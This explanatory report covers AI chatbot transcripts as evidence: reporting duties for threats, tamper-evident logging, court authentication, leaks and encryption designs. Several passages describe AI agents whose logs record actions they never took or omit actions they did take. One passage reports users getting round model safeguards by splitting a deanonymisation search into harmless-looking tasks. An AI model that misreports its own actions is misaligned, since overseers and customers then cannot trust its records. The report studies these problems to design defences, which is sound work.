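American law already requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse, between January and June 2026. The center reviews reports and sends them to the police. A similar body for violent threats could have specialists assess the threats before armed officers got involved.

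But such an image is usually illegal in itself, and software can often match it to a known file. A violent sentence might come from a novelist, a frightened teenager or someone describing a film, so a reviewer has to judge what the user means. The reviewer has only the text and perhaps a few minutes to do this, without the hours a therapist can spend with a patient.

A duty could also make companies report too much. If a company could face a lawsuit for missing a threat but not for a mistaken referral, its safest choice would be to send the police every doubtful case. In the example above, that could mean 100,000 reports instead of about 1,100, and officers might overlook the ones about real planners. People with violent thoughts they don't want to act on might also stop mentioning those thoughts to a chatbot, so it couldn't direct them to help.

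Legislators can avoid some of these problems by requiring companies to report threats they have found without requiring them to search for more. A duty to search would outlaw services such as Meta's Incognito Chat, which Meta can't read. In the United States, it could also turn companies into agents of the government under the Fourth Amendment, and defendants could then ask courts to exclude the evidence. But a company could avoid the narrower duty by not looking for threats.

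Under Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, hosting services must promptly inform the authorities when they become aware of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled.

The effect of a narrow duty would depend on what triggered it. OpenAI says its reviewers did not find a credible and imminent threat in Van Rootselaar's chats, so a duty that applied only when the company found one would have changed nothing. If OpenAI rejected two internal recommendations, as the lawsuit alleges, a duty triggered by a trained reviewer's recommendation would have sent the case to the police eight months before the attack.

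That trigger would be worth adopting, but only with legal protection for honest mistakes, whether in referring a conversation or in not referring it. Without that protection, reviewers would feel pressure to recommend a referral every time. The law should also require the company to send the AI's replies along with the user's prompts and to preserve the full record, so that the police and any later defence lawyer can read the same conversation.

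## How can anyone prove that a transcript is complete and unaltered?

Police and a defence lawyer can be sure of reading the same conversation only if each can check that nobody has changed it. At present they mostly have to trust whoever supplied the copy. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, observe that chat records in court have relied on seized devices, admissions, or the assumption that nobody altered the company's logs. Cryptographic methods known for decades can remove some of the need for trust by showing that nobody has changed a record since a certain moment, but they can't show that the record was accurate or complete at that moment.

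### Five ways a transcript can mislead

Anyone can fake a screenshot of a chat in a minute, because a web browser lets users edit the words on a page before they capture it. A company can change its own database just as easily. In the storm claim, where the agent promised 60 days to file and the policy allowed 30, both sides would have a motive to alter the transcript.

| Threat | In the storm claim | What detects it |
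|---|---|---|
| Forged screenshot | The agent wrote 30 days, and the customer changes it to 60 | A digital signature, which the customer can't produce for the false text |
| Edited log | The agent wrote 60 days, and the insurer changes it to 30 | A hash, hash chain or Merkle tree, if someone else holds the original result; a signed receipt |
| Deleted message | The insurer removes the sixth message | A hash chain or Merkle tree, on the same condition; a signed receipt |
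| Backdated log | The insurer writes a new log in month nine and dates it to the day of the chat | An outside timestamp |
| Record that was false when written | The agent reports sending an e-mail that it never sent | Only a separate record, such as the mail service's |

### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing 60 to 30 gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. If the customer had kept a hash of the chat from that day, anyone could later check whether the insurer's copy matched it. An extra space would also change the hash, so software first converts each record into a standard format.

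Giving the model the same prompt again cannot replace this check, because the model may generate a different answer. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) therefore limits its guarantee for agents to what the software logged at the time.

In a hash chain, each hash after the first covers both its own message and the previous hash. If the insurer edits the sixth message, the sixth, seventh and eighth hashes no longer match. If it deletes the message, the seventh entry refers to a hash that has no matching entry.

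But an insurer that controls the whole chain can recalculate the last three hashes, and the new chain will pass every check, so someone else has to hold a hash from the original. Changes at the end of a chain are also harder to detect. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed the last event, because no later entry depended on it. In the storm claim, the last message is the agent's report that it sent the e-mail.

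### The storm claim as a Merkle tree

A verifier who checks one message against the final hash of a chain also needs every later message. A Merkle tree lets someone prove a single message without revealing the others. The software first hashes each of the eight messages, which gives h1 to h8. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains, called the root.

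```
                        root
              /                      \
          h1-4 *                     h5-8
         /      \                  /       \
      h1-2      h3-4            h5-6       h7-8 *
      /  \      /  \            /  \       /  \
    h1    h2  h3    h4       h5 *   h6   h7    h8
```

Suppose the customer wants to prove the sixth message to an adjudicator who already has the root from a source that both sides trust. The customer supplies the message and the three hashes marked with an asterisk. The adjudicator then does four calculations:

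1. Hash the sixth message to get h6.
2. Join h5 and h6, and hash the pair to get h5-6.
3. Join that result with h7-8 and hash the pair to get h5-8.
4. Join h1-4 with that result and hash the pair to get the root.

If the result equals the trusted root, the sixth message was in the tree. If anyone changed 60 to 30, the first calculation gives a different h6, and the final result won't match the root. The adjudicator learns nothing about the other seven messages except hashes computed from them.

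The three hashes take 96 bytes. Doubling the number of messages adds one hash to the proof, so a log of *n* messages needs log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. For 2²⁰ messages (about a million), the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) measured 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries. An insurer could therefore put all its customers' chats from one day into a single tree and give outsiders only the 32-byte root.

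A tree works less well for showing that something was never written, such as the referral that Suzanne Adams's estate says ChatGPT never gave her son. Someone would have to open every message in his account, then use the root to confirm that none of the messages in the tree was missing.

Chatbot conversations also have branches, because users can edit an earlier question or ask for a new answer. A user who regenerated a reply until it was alarming could show only the last attempt. Xing and colleagues' system preserves the other attempts. It chains the messages within each branch, joins the branches of each conversation in a tree, and joins the conversations in a tree for the whole account. It also lets users share signed excerpts. The recipient can check that an excerpt is unaltered, but the user still chooses what goes into it.

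### Why short messages need a salt

A hash hides a long, unpredictable text well, but anyone can guess a short, predictable one. Someone who saw h6 and suspected that the message read something like "You have 60 days to file your claim" could use a laptop to hash that sentence with every number from 1 to 365 and check for a match in less than a second.

The remedy is a salt, a random string that the software adds to each message before hashing it. A 16-byte salt has 2¹²⁸ possible values, too many to try. To prove the sixth message, the customer reveals its text and its salt. Each message needs its own salt, or the adjudicator could use the sixth message's salt to guess the other messages. The customer must also receive the salts during the chat, because the text without its salt no longer matches the hash.

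*AEX* (Guan, 2026) recommends a similar random value, supplied by the user's software, for hashes of requests to language models. The value is optional so that existing software keeps working. A chatbot that answers questions about health or debts should always use one, since many of those questions are short and common.

### Signed receipts

A digital signature shows who issued a text. The insurer's software would keep a private key secret and publish a matching public key. It would use the private key to sign the hash of a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly create one without the private key.

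A signature that stays in the insurer's own log does little for the customer, because the insurer can edit the log and sign it again. A signed receipt solves this by putting the signature in the customer's hands. With the sixth message, the customer's browser would receive a receipt containing:

- the message numbers and the time
- the salted hashes of the customer's question and the agent's answer
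- the hash of the previous receipt
- the insurer's signature on all of this

The browser would check the signature and save the receipt with the text and the salts. If the insurer later denied promising 60 days, the customer could produce all three, and anyone could verify them with the public key. The insurer could still claim that someone had stolen its private key, but it would need evidence of a theft.

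Because each receipt includes the hash of the one before, the customer can't drop an exchange from the middle of the chat without detection, but they could still hide the end. If the agent had added a ninth message correcting the deadline to 30 days, the customer could produce the earlier receipts and leave out the last one. Xing and colleagues deal with this by having both the user and the company sign the state of the account after each change. The insurer could then prove that the customer's device had confirmed the correction.

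It also matters which company signs. In Guan's design, the AI company attaches a signature that links its reply to the request it received. For the storm chat, this would show what the model returned to the insurer, but not what the customer saw. The design lets intermediaries add signed receipts for any changes they make, but a signature from the insurer on the words it displayed would serve the customer better. The user's software can also mark the AI company's signature as required, in which case the service should return an error rather than omit it.

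Users can sometimes get a substitute without the company's help. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) describes a method in which an outside notary takes part in the encrypted connection between a user and a website. The notary signs the data without seeing the text, and the user can later reveal some parts and black out others. *VET Your Agent* (2025) uses the same approach and calls the notary "semi-trusted". A notary who colluded with the user could help forge a transcript. The storm customer would have needed to run the software during the chat. A ChatGPT user could instead reopen a saved conversation months later and prove what OpenAI's server displayed when they reopened it.

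### Outside timestamps and witnesses

The time in a receipt comes from the insurer's own clock. To get independent evidence of the date, the insurer can send a hash to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement that the hash existed at a given time. RFC 3161 is the internet standard for this. The authority never sees the chat, and one timestamp on a Merkle root covers every message in the tree.

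If an insurer rewrote its log in month nine, an honest timestamping authority would not backdate the new version to the day of the chat. But a timestamp proves only that the log existed by the stamped time. An insurer that waits a week before sending the log's hash can edit the log during that week, so the timestamps should follow a fixed schedule that outsiders can monitor.

*Mandato* (2026) applies this method to the actions of AI agents and proposes using providers qualified under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic signatures. European courts must presume that a qualified timestamp gives the correct time and that nobody has changed the data since, although the other side can rebut that presumption.

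Someone who steals a signing key could also backdate a record by signing a false receipt and dating it before the theft. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) therefore uses the time when a public log recorded the receipt instead of the time written in it.

Even with signatures and timestamps, a company can show different logs to different people. Suppose the insurer keeps one version with a promise of 60 days in the sixth message and another with a promise of 30. It gives the customer the root of the first and a regulator the root of the second. Each version is consistent, and each root has a valid signature. People can detect the deception only by comparing the roots. Two different signed roots for the same log at the same moment are strong evidence against the insurer.

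Independent organisations called witnesses make that comparison routine. They receive every new root, check that the new log contains the whole of the old one, and add their signatures. The customer's software and the regulator's would accept only a root that enough witnesses had signed, so the insurer couldn't maintain two versions without the witnesses' help. The idea grew out of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The witnesses see only roots and hashes, so they don't learn what the customers wrote.

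Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this threat by creating ten alternative versions of a log, each branching off at a different point. Hash chains and Merkle trees alone detected none of them, but comparing the logs with roots published on a blockchain exposed all ten. Xing and colleagues instead have a user's devices compare roots with each other. That could protect someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop, but not the storm customer, who opened one chat in one browser.

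### Message franking

Encrypted messaging services had to solve a similar problem when users report abuse. With end-to-end encryption, the service can't read the messages it carries, so it needs a way to check that a user who reports a threat didn't invent it. Facebook's solution, called message franking, works in four steps:

1. The sender's app computes a commitment, a keyed hash that fixes the message without revealing it, and puts the key inside the encrypted message.
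2. Facebook adds a tag to the commitment, which it computes with a secret key of its own, and delivers everything to the recipient.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message and rejects it if it doesn't match the commitment.
4. If the recipient reports the message, Facebook receives the text, the key and the tag, and checks that they fit together.

Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart analysed this scheme in 2017 and, according to *Outside Looking In* (2022), defined two properties it needs. Sender binding stops a sender from creating a message that the recipient can read but can't successfully report. Receiver binding stops a recipient from framing the sender for words the sender never wrote. Facebook's separate scheme for attachments turned out to lack sender binding.

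Signed receipts would suit chatbots better than franking. Facebook can judge a report because it stands between the two users, but in the storm claim the insurer is a party to the dispute. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can check a franking tag, so the customer would have to ask the insurer to confirm evidence against itself.

Facebook kept outsiders from checking whether messages were authentic so that participants in a leaked private chat could still deny having written it. *SoK* (2022), a review of moderation in encrypted systems, describes this deniability as a fundamental goal of Facebook's scheme. Signed receipts weaken that protection, because a thief who stole them along with the text and the salts could prove that an embarrassing conversation was real. Users should therefore be able to delete their receipts, and a chatbot for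 intimate subjects could make them optional.

The 2017 work dealt with reports of single messages. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) extends the method to selected parts of a conversation, so a moderator can verify the order of the messages as well as their contents. Order matters with chatbots too, because prompts like the Brazilian farmer's are hard to interpret without the replies around them.

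### Three recent systems

Researchers have built prototypes that combine these techniques. One by Bindschaedler and colleagues records each action an agent takes, including who approved it and what it changed. Zhang's PunkGo is for people who run agents on their own computers. VCT, by Xing and colleagues, covers chatbot conversations.

| System | Design | Measured overhead | Admitted limits |
|---|---|---|---|
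| Agent Flight Recorder | Hash chain, a Merkle tree for every 100 events, roots on a public blockchain | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log | Misses actions that bypass it; can't vouch for entries made after an attacker takes over the computer |
| PunkGo | A small trusted program checks each action against the agent's permissions and logs it in a Merkle tree | Median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action | A user with full control of the computer can rebuild the log; it records what the agent claims to have done |
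| VCT | Trees of branches and conversations; the user and the company both sign the root | About 9 milliseconds to update an account of 20 conversations with realistic texts; 0.9% more storage | Doesn't check whether answers are correct; doesn't cover the replacement of compromised keys |

These delays are negligible compared with the seconds a model may take to reply. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check an agent's actions before they run and keep tamper-evident records of them. But the figures come from prototypes. Xing and colleagues left out network delays, and Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly synthetic events. Some parts also scale badly for now. PunkGo took 19 milliseconds to generate a proof from 10,000 entries, and Zhang found a test with 100,000 impractical.

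Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a blockchain because two organisations in a dispute may not have agreed in advance on an authority to trust. At the prices they assumed, this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They did not test timestamp authorities, but they accept that these may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one. A timestamp authority is probably enough for a consumer dispute like the storm claim, because a judge can assess its reliability even if the parties did not agree on it beforehand.

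Even if cost doesn't stop services from issuing receipts, a lack of incentive might. Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to issue them. An insurer that did would give its customers evidence to use against it, although receipts would also protect honest insurers against forged screenshots.

### What an intact log can leave out

A log can pass every cryptographic check and still be incomplete, because a hash protects only what the software wrote down. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm whose agent sends documents by e-mail. The agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain, and it lists three external e-mails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through, shows four such e-mails from the same account.

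Only the gateway's log showed the fourth e-mail. The agent may have sent it outside its logged path, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao would treat the e-mail's compliance with the firm's rules as undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

Zhao also cites an experiment with agent software that kept a hash chain over its own log. The chain flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that researchers planted, while a log kept outside the software flagged them all. *Mandato* says an auditor can verify that a log is complete without trusting its operator, but by Zhao's reasoning that can apply only to actions that reached the log.

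Entries can also disappear by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured the losses when several processes wrote to the same log at once. The log lost 9.66% of records with two processes and 31.32% with eight, in both cases without an error message. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid such collisions by passing all events through a single writer. An insurer whose agent serves hundreds of customers at once would need a similar precaution, or it might lose the sixth message and appear to have destroyed evidence.

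The best check on completeness is therefore a second record that the agent and its operator don't write. In Figuera's system, Sello, each service that an agent contacts signs a receipt for what it received, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log with outside witnesses. In the storm claim, the mail service would sign a receipt for the confirmation e-mail. Figuera admits that the system can't expose a service that colludes with the agent's operator. An agent that never contacts a service also leaves no receipt, but if the agent reported sending an e-mail and the mail service normally issued receipts, the missing receipt would give the customer good reason to doubt the agent.

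For the conversation itself, the second record is the customer's copy. If an insurer left the sixth of eight messages out of its log from the start, the other seven would still form a valid hash chain, but the customer's receipt for the sixth would reveal the gap.

### Erasing the text and keeping the hash

A permanent log may be compatible with the right to erasure, because a Merkle tree doesn't need the text of the messages. The insurer can delete every message and salt from the storm chat and keep the eight hashes, and proofs for all the other chats in the tree will still work. The remaining hashes look random, and without the salts nobody can test a guess against them. A customer who saved the text, the salts and the receipts could still prove what the sixth message said years after the insurer erased its copy.

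It is unsettled whether the remaining hashes are personal data under the GDPR. European regulators generally treat an ordinary hash of personal data as personal data too, because someone may be able to guess what produced it. Destroying the salt removes most of that risk. In 2018 guidance on blockchains, the French regulator, CNIL, suggested that destroying the secret key behind a keyed hash has nearly the same effect as erasure, but it didn't declare the two legally equivalent. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data stripped of direct identifiers may be personal data for one holder but not another, depending on whether the holder has reasonable means of identifying the person.

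That reasoning favours an insurer that has destroyed the salts and kept nothing linking the hashes to a customer. It doesn't help an insurer that stores a policy number beside each hash, because the log would still show that the customer had a chat at 14:02. VCT keeps a marker and a time for each deleted conversation. This helps to expose a company that deletes evidence, but it also leaves a trace of a conversation the user wanted deleted. An insurer can leave less behind by building a small hash tree for each chat and later deleting everything in it except the root.

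Some designs encrypt the text and destroy the key instead of deleting the text itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that the operator must also destroy the master material, because their software can regenerate the individual keys from it. They don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR. In their view, compliance depends on the jurisdiction, what the remaining metadata can be linked to and how long the operator keeps the metadata.

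### Authentication in court

American courts admit chats without cryptographic proof. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the party offering an item must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. The storm customer could testify that the screenshot shows the chat as it appeared, and details such as the policy number would support this. The insurer could describe how its logging system works and show that it produces accurate results. This standard is easy to meet, and the other side can still argue to the jury that the item is fake.

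Rule 902 lists evidence that needs no live witness to authenticate it. Two paragraphs added in December 2017 cover electronic records. Rule 902(13) applies to records generated by an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result, so an engineer at the insurer could certify the log in writing. Rule 902(14) applies to data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if a qualified person certifies the copy through "a process of digital identification". According to the drafting committee's notes, the usual method is to compare hashes. In both cases, the party offering the evidence must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge the certification before the trial.

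A certificate under Rule 902(14) doesn't prove that a transcript was unaltered before it was copied. If an examiner copies the customer's phone in month nine and the hashes match, the copy is identical to what was on the phone then, but the customer could have edited the transcript in month eight. A receipt or an outside timestamp from the day of the chat would also cover the time before the copy was made.

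So far, authenticity has rarely been the main issue. Nobody disputed Jake Moffatt's screenshot, and the Raine family and OpenAI quote from the same chats. Signed receipts would matter most when a company denies what its agent wrote or has deleted its log, and in small disputes where neither side can afford a forensic examiner.

The committee also explains in its notes that a certificate establishes only authenticity, so the other side can still object to the evidence on other grounds, such as hearsay. A certificate also doesn't show that the words are true. This hardly matters for the sixth message in the storm claim, because the customer needs to prove only that the agent promised 60 days. It matters a great deal for the eighth, because a valid signature would prove that the agent reported sending an e-mail, but not that it sent one. Similarly, a perfect record of the Strasbourg man's chat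 would not show whether he meant his threat.

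## How can transcripts be kept without exposing the people in them?

Anyone who keeps a transcript as evidence also has to keep it away from people with no good reason to read it. Companies can remove names before others see the text, or encrypt it so that even their own staff can't read it. Both methods make the transcript safer to keep but harder to use when something has gone wrong.

### How stored chats have leaked

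In July 2025 Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had shared the chats through a link and ticked a box that made them "discoverable", though some probably didn't realise that strangers could then find them. OpenAI removed the option after a backlash, but 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared chats. In August Forbes found more than 370,000 Grok conversations in search results, and their users had not been warned that this could happen. King, Klyman and colleagues found in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that Amazon also posted shared chats from its Nova chatbot for search engines to index, though it removed the user's name.

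In other cases, conversations were exposed even though users had shared nothing. Chat & Ask AI is an app that passes people's questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An independent researcher claims to have accessed 300 million of its messages from more than 25 million users, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* traces the exposure to a wrongly configured database and reports that the messages included questions about suicide methods. The app kept its own copy of the conversations, so securing OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers would not have prevented the exposure.

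In October 2026, Cybernews researchers found an open storage folder belonging to 302.ai, a platform that offers models from many companies. It contained 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026). The files also included customer-support logs about sex dolls, and *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that there were business documents too. Cybernews did not confirm that anyone had misused the data. Misuse of open databases often goes unconfirmed because a stranger who copies a file may leave no trace that the owner notices.

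*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment by the security researcher HD Moore that measured leaks nobody had reported. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a different fake secret, such as a password or the access key to an empty cloud account, and went to only one provider. Moore controlled the systems that the secrets appeared to open, so he could trace any attempt to use one to the provider that had leaked it. He found that three providers had been breached without knowing it, that resellers of AI services had logged prompts, and that privacy settings sometimes had no effect.

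The experiment can only undercount leaks, because it detects a theft only when the thief tries to use the stolen secret. A thief has an obvious reason to try a cloud key, but the experiment would not detect the theft of a conversation about a miscarriage.

### People paid to read conversations

According to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), OpenAI is hiring hundreds of outside contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Internal documents show them training the chatbot to flatter people less, a purpose many users would support. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but the company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through.

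Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that reviewers can see a summary of the user's stored memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. OpenAI warns in the documentation for its personal information filter that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is limited.

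In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over such reviews. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court appears to have ruled on these allegations. Cox's report supports the claim that outsiders read chats, but the users would still have to show that OpenAI misled them, and the company can point to its policies. Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company did not answer until after the report was published, when it pointed to a help page.

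European users may have a stronger argument. Constantin notes that in *EDPS v SRB* the EU's Court of Justice assessed the duty to inform people from the perspective of the company that collects their data, so OpenAI can't excuse a lack of notice by showing that its contractors can't identify anyone.

AI companies commonly have people review conversations. Anthropic confirmed that it does this for customers who switch on the relevant setting, and says it removes account identifiers. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on projects about personalised AI may see certain personal information. Of the five chatbots Christakis compared, only Gemini's interface warned users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

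### Why removing names may not be enough

Software can find e-mail addresses and policy numbers in a chat fairly reliably, because both have a recognisable form. Ordinary facts are harder to remove, and a few of them together can identify a person. Suppose a user mentions living in a city of 200,000 people, teaching chemistry and having twins. If one resident in 2,000 teaches chemistry, the first two facts fit about 100 people, and if one in 50 of those has twins, all three fit about two.

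The risk of identifying people from records stripped of their names predates chatbots. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches for local services and for people with her surname.

That took reporters some research, which AI agents can now do with little human effort. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists. In a paper the next month, Tianshi Li used widely available models that could search the web to examine 24 of the scientists' interviews. The models linked six of the 24 to specific scientific works, which gave Li the authors' names and in some cases pointed to a single interviewee.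 Li found that the models' safeguards did little to prevent this, because a user could divide the search into tasks that each looked harmless.

Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested the method on a larger scale in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They took online profiles whose owners they knew, hid the identities and asked a system built on language models to match them. The system extracted clues from each person's writing, searched for profiles with similar clues and compared the best candidates in detail. At its best, it found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy.

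Neither experiment measures the risk for an average ChatGPT conversation. Scientists who describe a published project are unusually easy to find, and Lermen and colleagues mostly used public posts by people who had another profile to match them to. A request for a lasagne recipe may not identify anyone, but a long conversation about a divorce contains many clues, and a user's whole history contains more. OpenAI removed identifying details from the logs it had to produce for The New York Times, but Li's result is a reason to keep the court's limits on who may read them.

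A company could remove more of the text, but the details that identify people are often important. The storm claimant's date and location would help a stranger find the claimant, but would also help an adjudicator decide whether the policy covered the damage. De-identified chats are therefore more useful for research on many conversations than for a dispute about one. Showing reviewers single conversations without a memory summary would reduce the risk of identification with little effect on that research.

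### A key that only the user holds

Most companies already encrypt stored data, but they hold the keys. This protects the data if someone steals a disk, but not if an employee has permission to read the database, or if the database is misconfigured and decrypts records for anyone who queries it.

With client-side encryption, the user's phone or computer creates the key and encrypts the history before the company stores it. A thief who copied the company's database would get unreadable text, and so would a court that ordered the company to produce it. OpenAI has described ChatGPT conversations as "among the most sensitive information in your digital life", and in November 2025 it said its long-term plans included client-side encryption for them. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted e-mail, already stores the history of its Lumo chatbot in a form it can't read.

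Encrypting conversations is harder for a chatbot than for a messaging service because the model has to read a message to answer it. The message, along with any earlier ones the model needs, is therefore readable on the company's servers for a few seconds. Users have to trust the company not to save a copy during that time. They also have to trust the app that creates the encryption key, since the same company usually writes the app and could change it in an update.

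### Hardware the company can't see into

Confidential computing is meant to protect those few seconds. The server's processor keeps part of its memory encrypted, so other software on the machine can't read what happens there, even if an administrator runs it. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The phone asks the server for an attestation, a report signed with a key inside the processor that identifies the software running in the protected memory.
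2. The phone compares the report with a public list of approved software and stops if it finds no match.
3. The phone encrypts the message so that only the approved software can decrypt it.
4. The model answers inside the protected memory, and the software encrypts the reply and discards the conversation.

Apple has used this approach since 2024 for the AI features on its devices. Christakis notes that WhatsApp adopted it in 2025, using AMD processors, for features that work on people's messages. Meta's Incognito Chat for WhatsApp applies it to whole conversations with a chatbot. Only the user can read the chat, and no copy is stored that a hacker or a court could obtain.

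The user has to trust AMD's processor, the people who inspect the approved software, and the WhatsApp app itself. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from recent AMD and Intel systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which most hackers don't have but the company running the data centre does. Users of a private chatbot are partly trying to protect themselves from that company. Confidential computing makes it difficult and risky for an insider to read conversations secretly, but not impossible.

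The method works even if the chat is kept. The protected software could encrypt the transcript with the user's key and return it, perhaps with a signed receipt, which would give the user a lasting record without giving Meta one.

### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposes a Sealed Mode, a separate, clearly labelled part of a chatbot that would give the strongest protection to the conversations that most need it, such as those about health and wellbeing. The company could not use these chats for training or advertising, or include them in random quality checks. With the user's permission, the chatbot could save medicines and allergies in a health profile. The user could view and delete this profile, and the rest of the service could not use it.

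Sealed Mode would go further than the temporary chats that companies already offer, which staff may still be able to read. Staff could open a conversation only after a serious trigger, such as an imminent threat of self-harm. Their access would cover only that case, and a log they could not alter would record it for independent reviewers.

People might use such a mode to hide abuse. Christakis answers that the mode could refuse questions unrelated to health and keep a few automatic checks. He concedes that software would not sort topics perfectly. A conversation that begins with insomnia can turn to a plan to hurt someone, and the company then has to decide whether it is still about health.

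Users would have to trust the company to follow its own rules unless the technology enforced them. Christakis suggests client-side encryption and confidential computing as ways to enforce them, but leaves the choice to each company. That choice largely determines who can read what. A court can order a company to use any key it keeps for emergencies. Without such a key, reviewers can see only what the automatic checks pass to them while the model is answering. Christakis also leaves open who would check that the company follows its rules, from the company itself to a regulator that certifies the service, but he insists that someone independent must be able to check.

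### A key split between three parties

A company can split the key to a record among several parties, so that the record can still be opened but no party can open it alone. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret into shares, so that a chosen number of them can recover it and any fewer reveal nothing. If the rule is two out of three, each share is a point on a straight line, and any two of the points determine the line.

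The software treats the key as a number *s*, picks a random number *a*, and calculates a share for each holder *x*:

f(x) = s + ax (mod p)

*p* is a prime number larger than any possible key, and "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. Real keys are far too large to guess, but small numbers show how the method works. If *p* is 97, the secret is 42 and the random number *a* is 15, the three shares are 57, 72 and 87. The holders of the first and third shares can subtract 57 from 87 and divide by two to get 15, then subtract 15 from 57 to recover 42. Someone with only the first share learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret from 0 to 96 has exactly one value of *a* that would produce 57.

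In the storm claim, the customer, the insurer and an independent trustee could each hold a share, and it would take two of them to open the chat. The customer and the trustee could open it if the insurer refused to cooperate. The insurer and the trustee could open it after the customer's death or on a court's order, and the customer and the insurer could open it to settle an ordinary complaint.

The protection also depends on how the keys and records are handled. Whoever creates the key sees all of it, so the customer's device should create it and then delete its copy of the whole key. Each chat needs its own key, or opening one chat would open them all. The customer also has to trust the trustee not to open records whenever the insurer asks. Splitting the key doesn't stop anyone from deleting the encrypted text, so the customer and the trustee should also have copies of that text.

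| Design | Who can read the chat while the model answers | Who can read the saved copy | What a court could get from the company alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary storage | The company | The company, its reviewers and the user | The chat |
| Key held by the user | The company | The user | Encrypted text |
| Protected hardware with no storage | Nobody outside the protected software, unless an attack succeeds | Nobody, unless the user saved one | Nothing |
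| Sealed Mode | Depends on the technology | The user, and a few staff after a serious trigger if the company keeps a key | Whatever the company can decrypt |
| Key split between three parties | The company, unless it also uses protected hardware | Any two holders together | Encrypted text and one share |

### When the company can't read the conversation

Christakis observes that if a company can't read a conversation, police, litigants and thieves will find it hard to get it from the company, but that the company also can't step in to prevent harm. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI was able to flag the attacker's account only because it could read her chats, but it then didn't tell the police.

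Software inside protected hardware can still refuse a dangerous request or suggest a crisis line. It could also send an alert outside the hardware, but users' privacy would then depend on which subjects trigger an alert. Apple faced this problem in 2021, when it planned to have iPhones check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them. Critics warned that governments would demand that Apple search for other images too, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year. A chatbot's alert would be less precise than a match to a known image, so a list of triggers limited to immediate threats to life would be easier to defend than one covering crime in general.

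Complaints are easier to handle than threats, because the person complaining usually wants someone to read the chat. If only the storm claimant held the key, they could decrypt that one conversation for the insurer and keep the others private. But they could also refuse to decrypt it if it would hurt their case. A dishonest customer could claim that the agent had promised 60 days, knowing that the encrypted transcript showed 30. A tribunal might hold the refusal to decrypt it against the customer, just as it might penalize an insurer that hid its log.

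An insurer therefore has a good reason to keep a readable copy of its customers' chats, with strict limits on which staff can open it. User-held keys make more sense for a general chatbot, where people discuss their health and relationships and most conversations never lead to a dispute. However, if one user reports that the chatbot recommended a dangerous mix of medicines, the company can correct the model but can't search the chats to find and warn other people who received the same advice.

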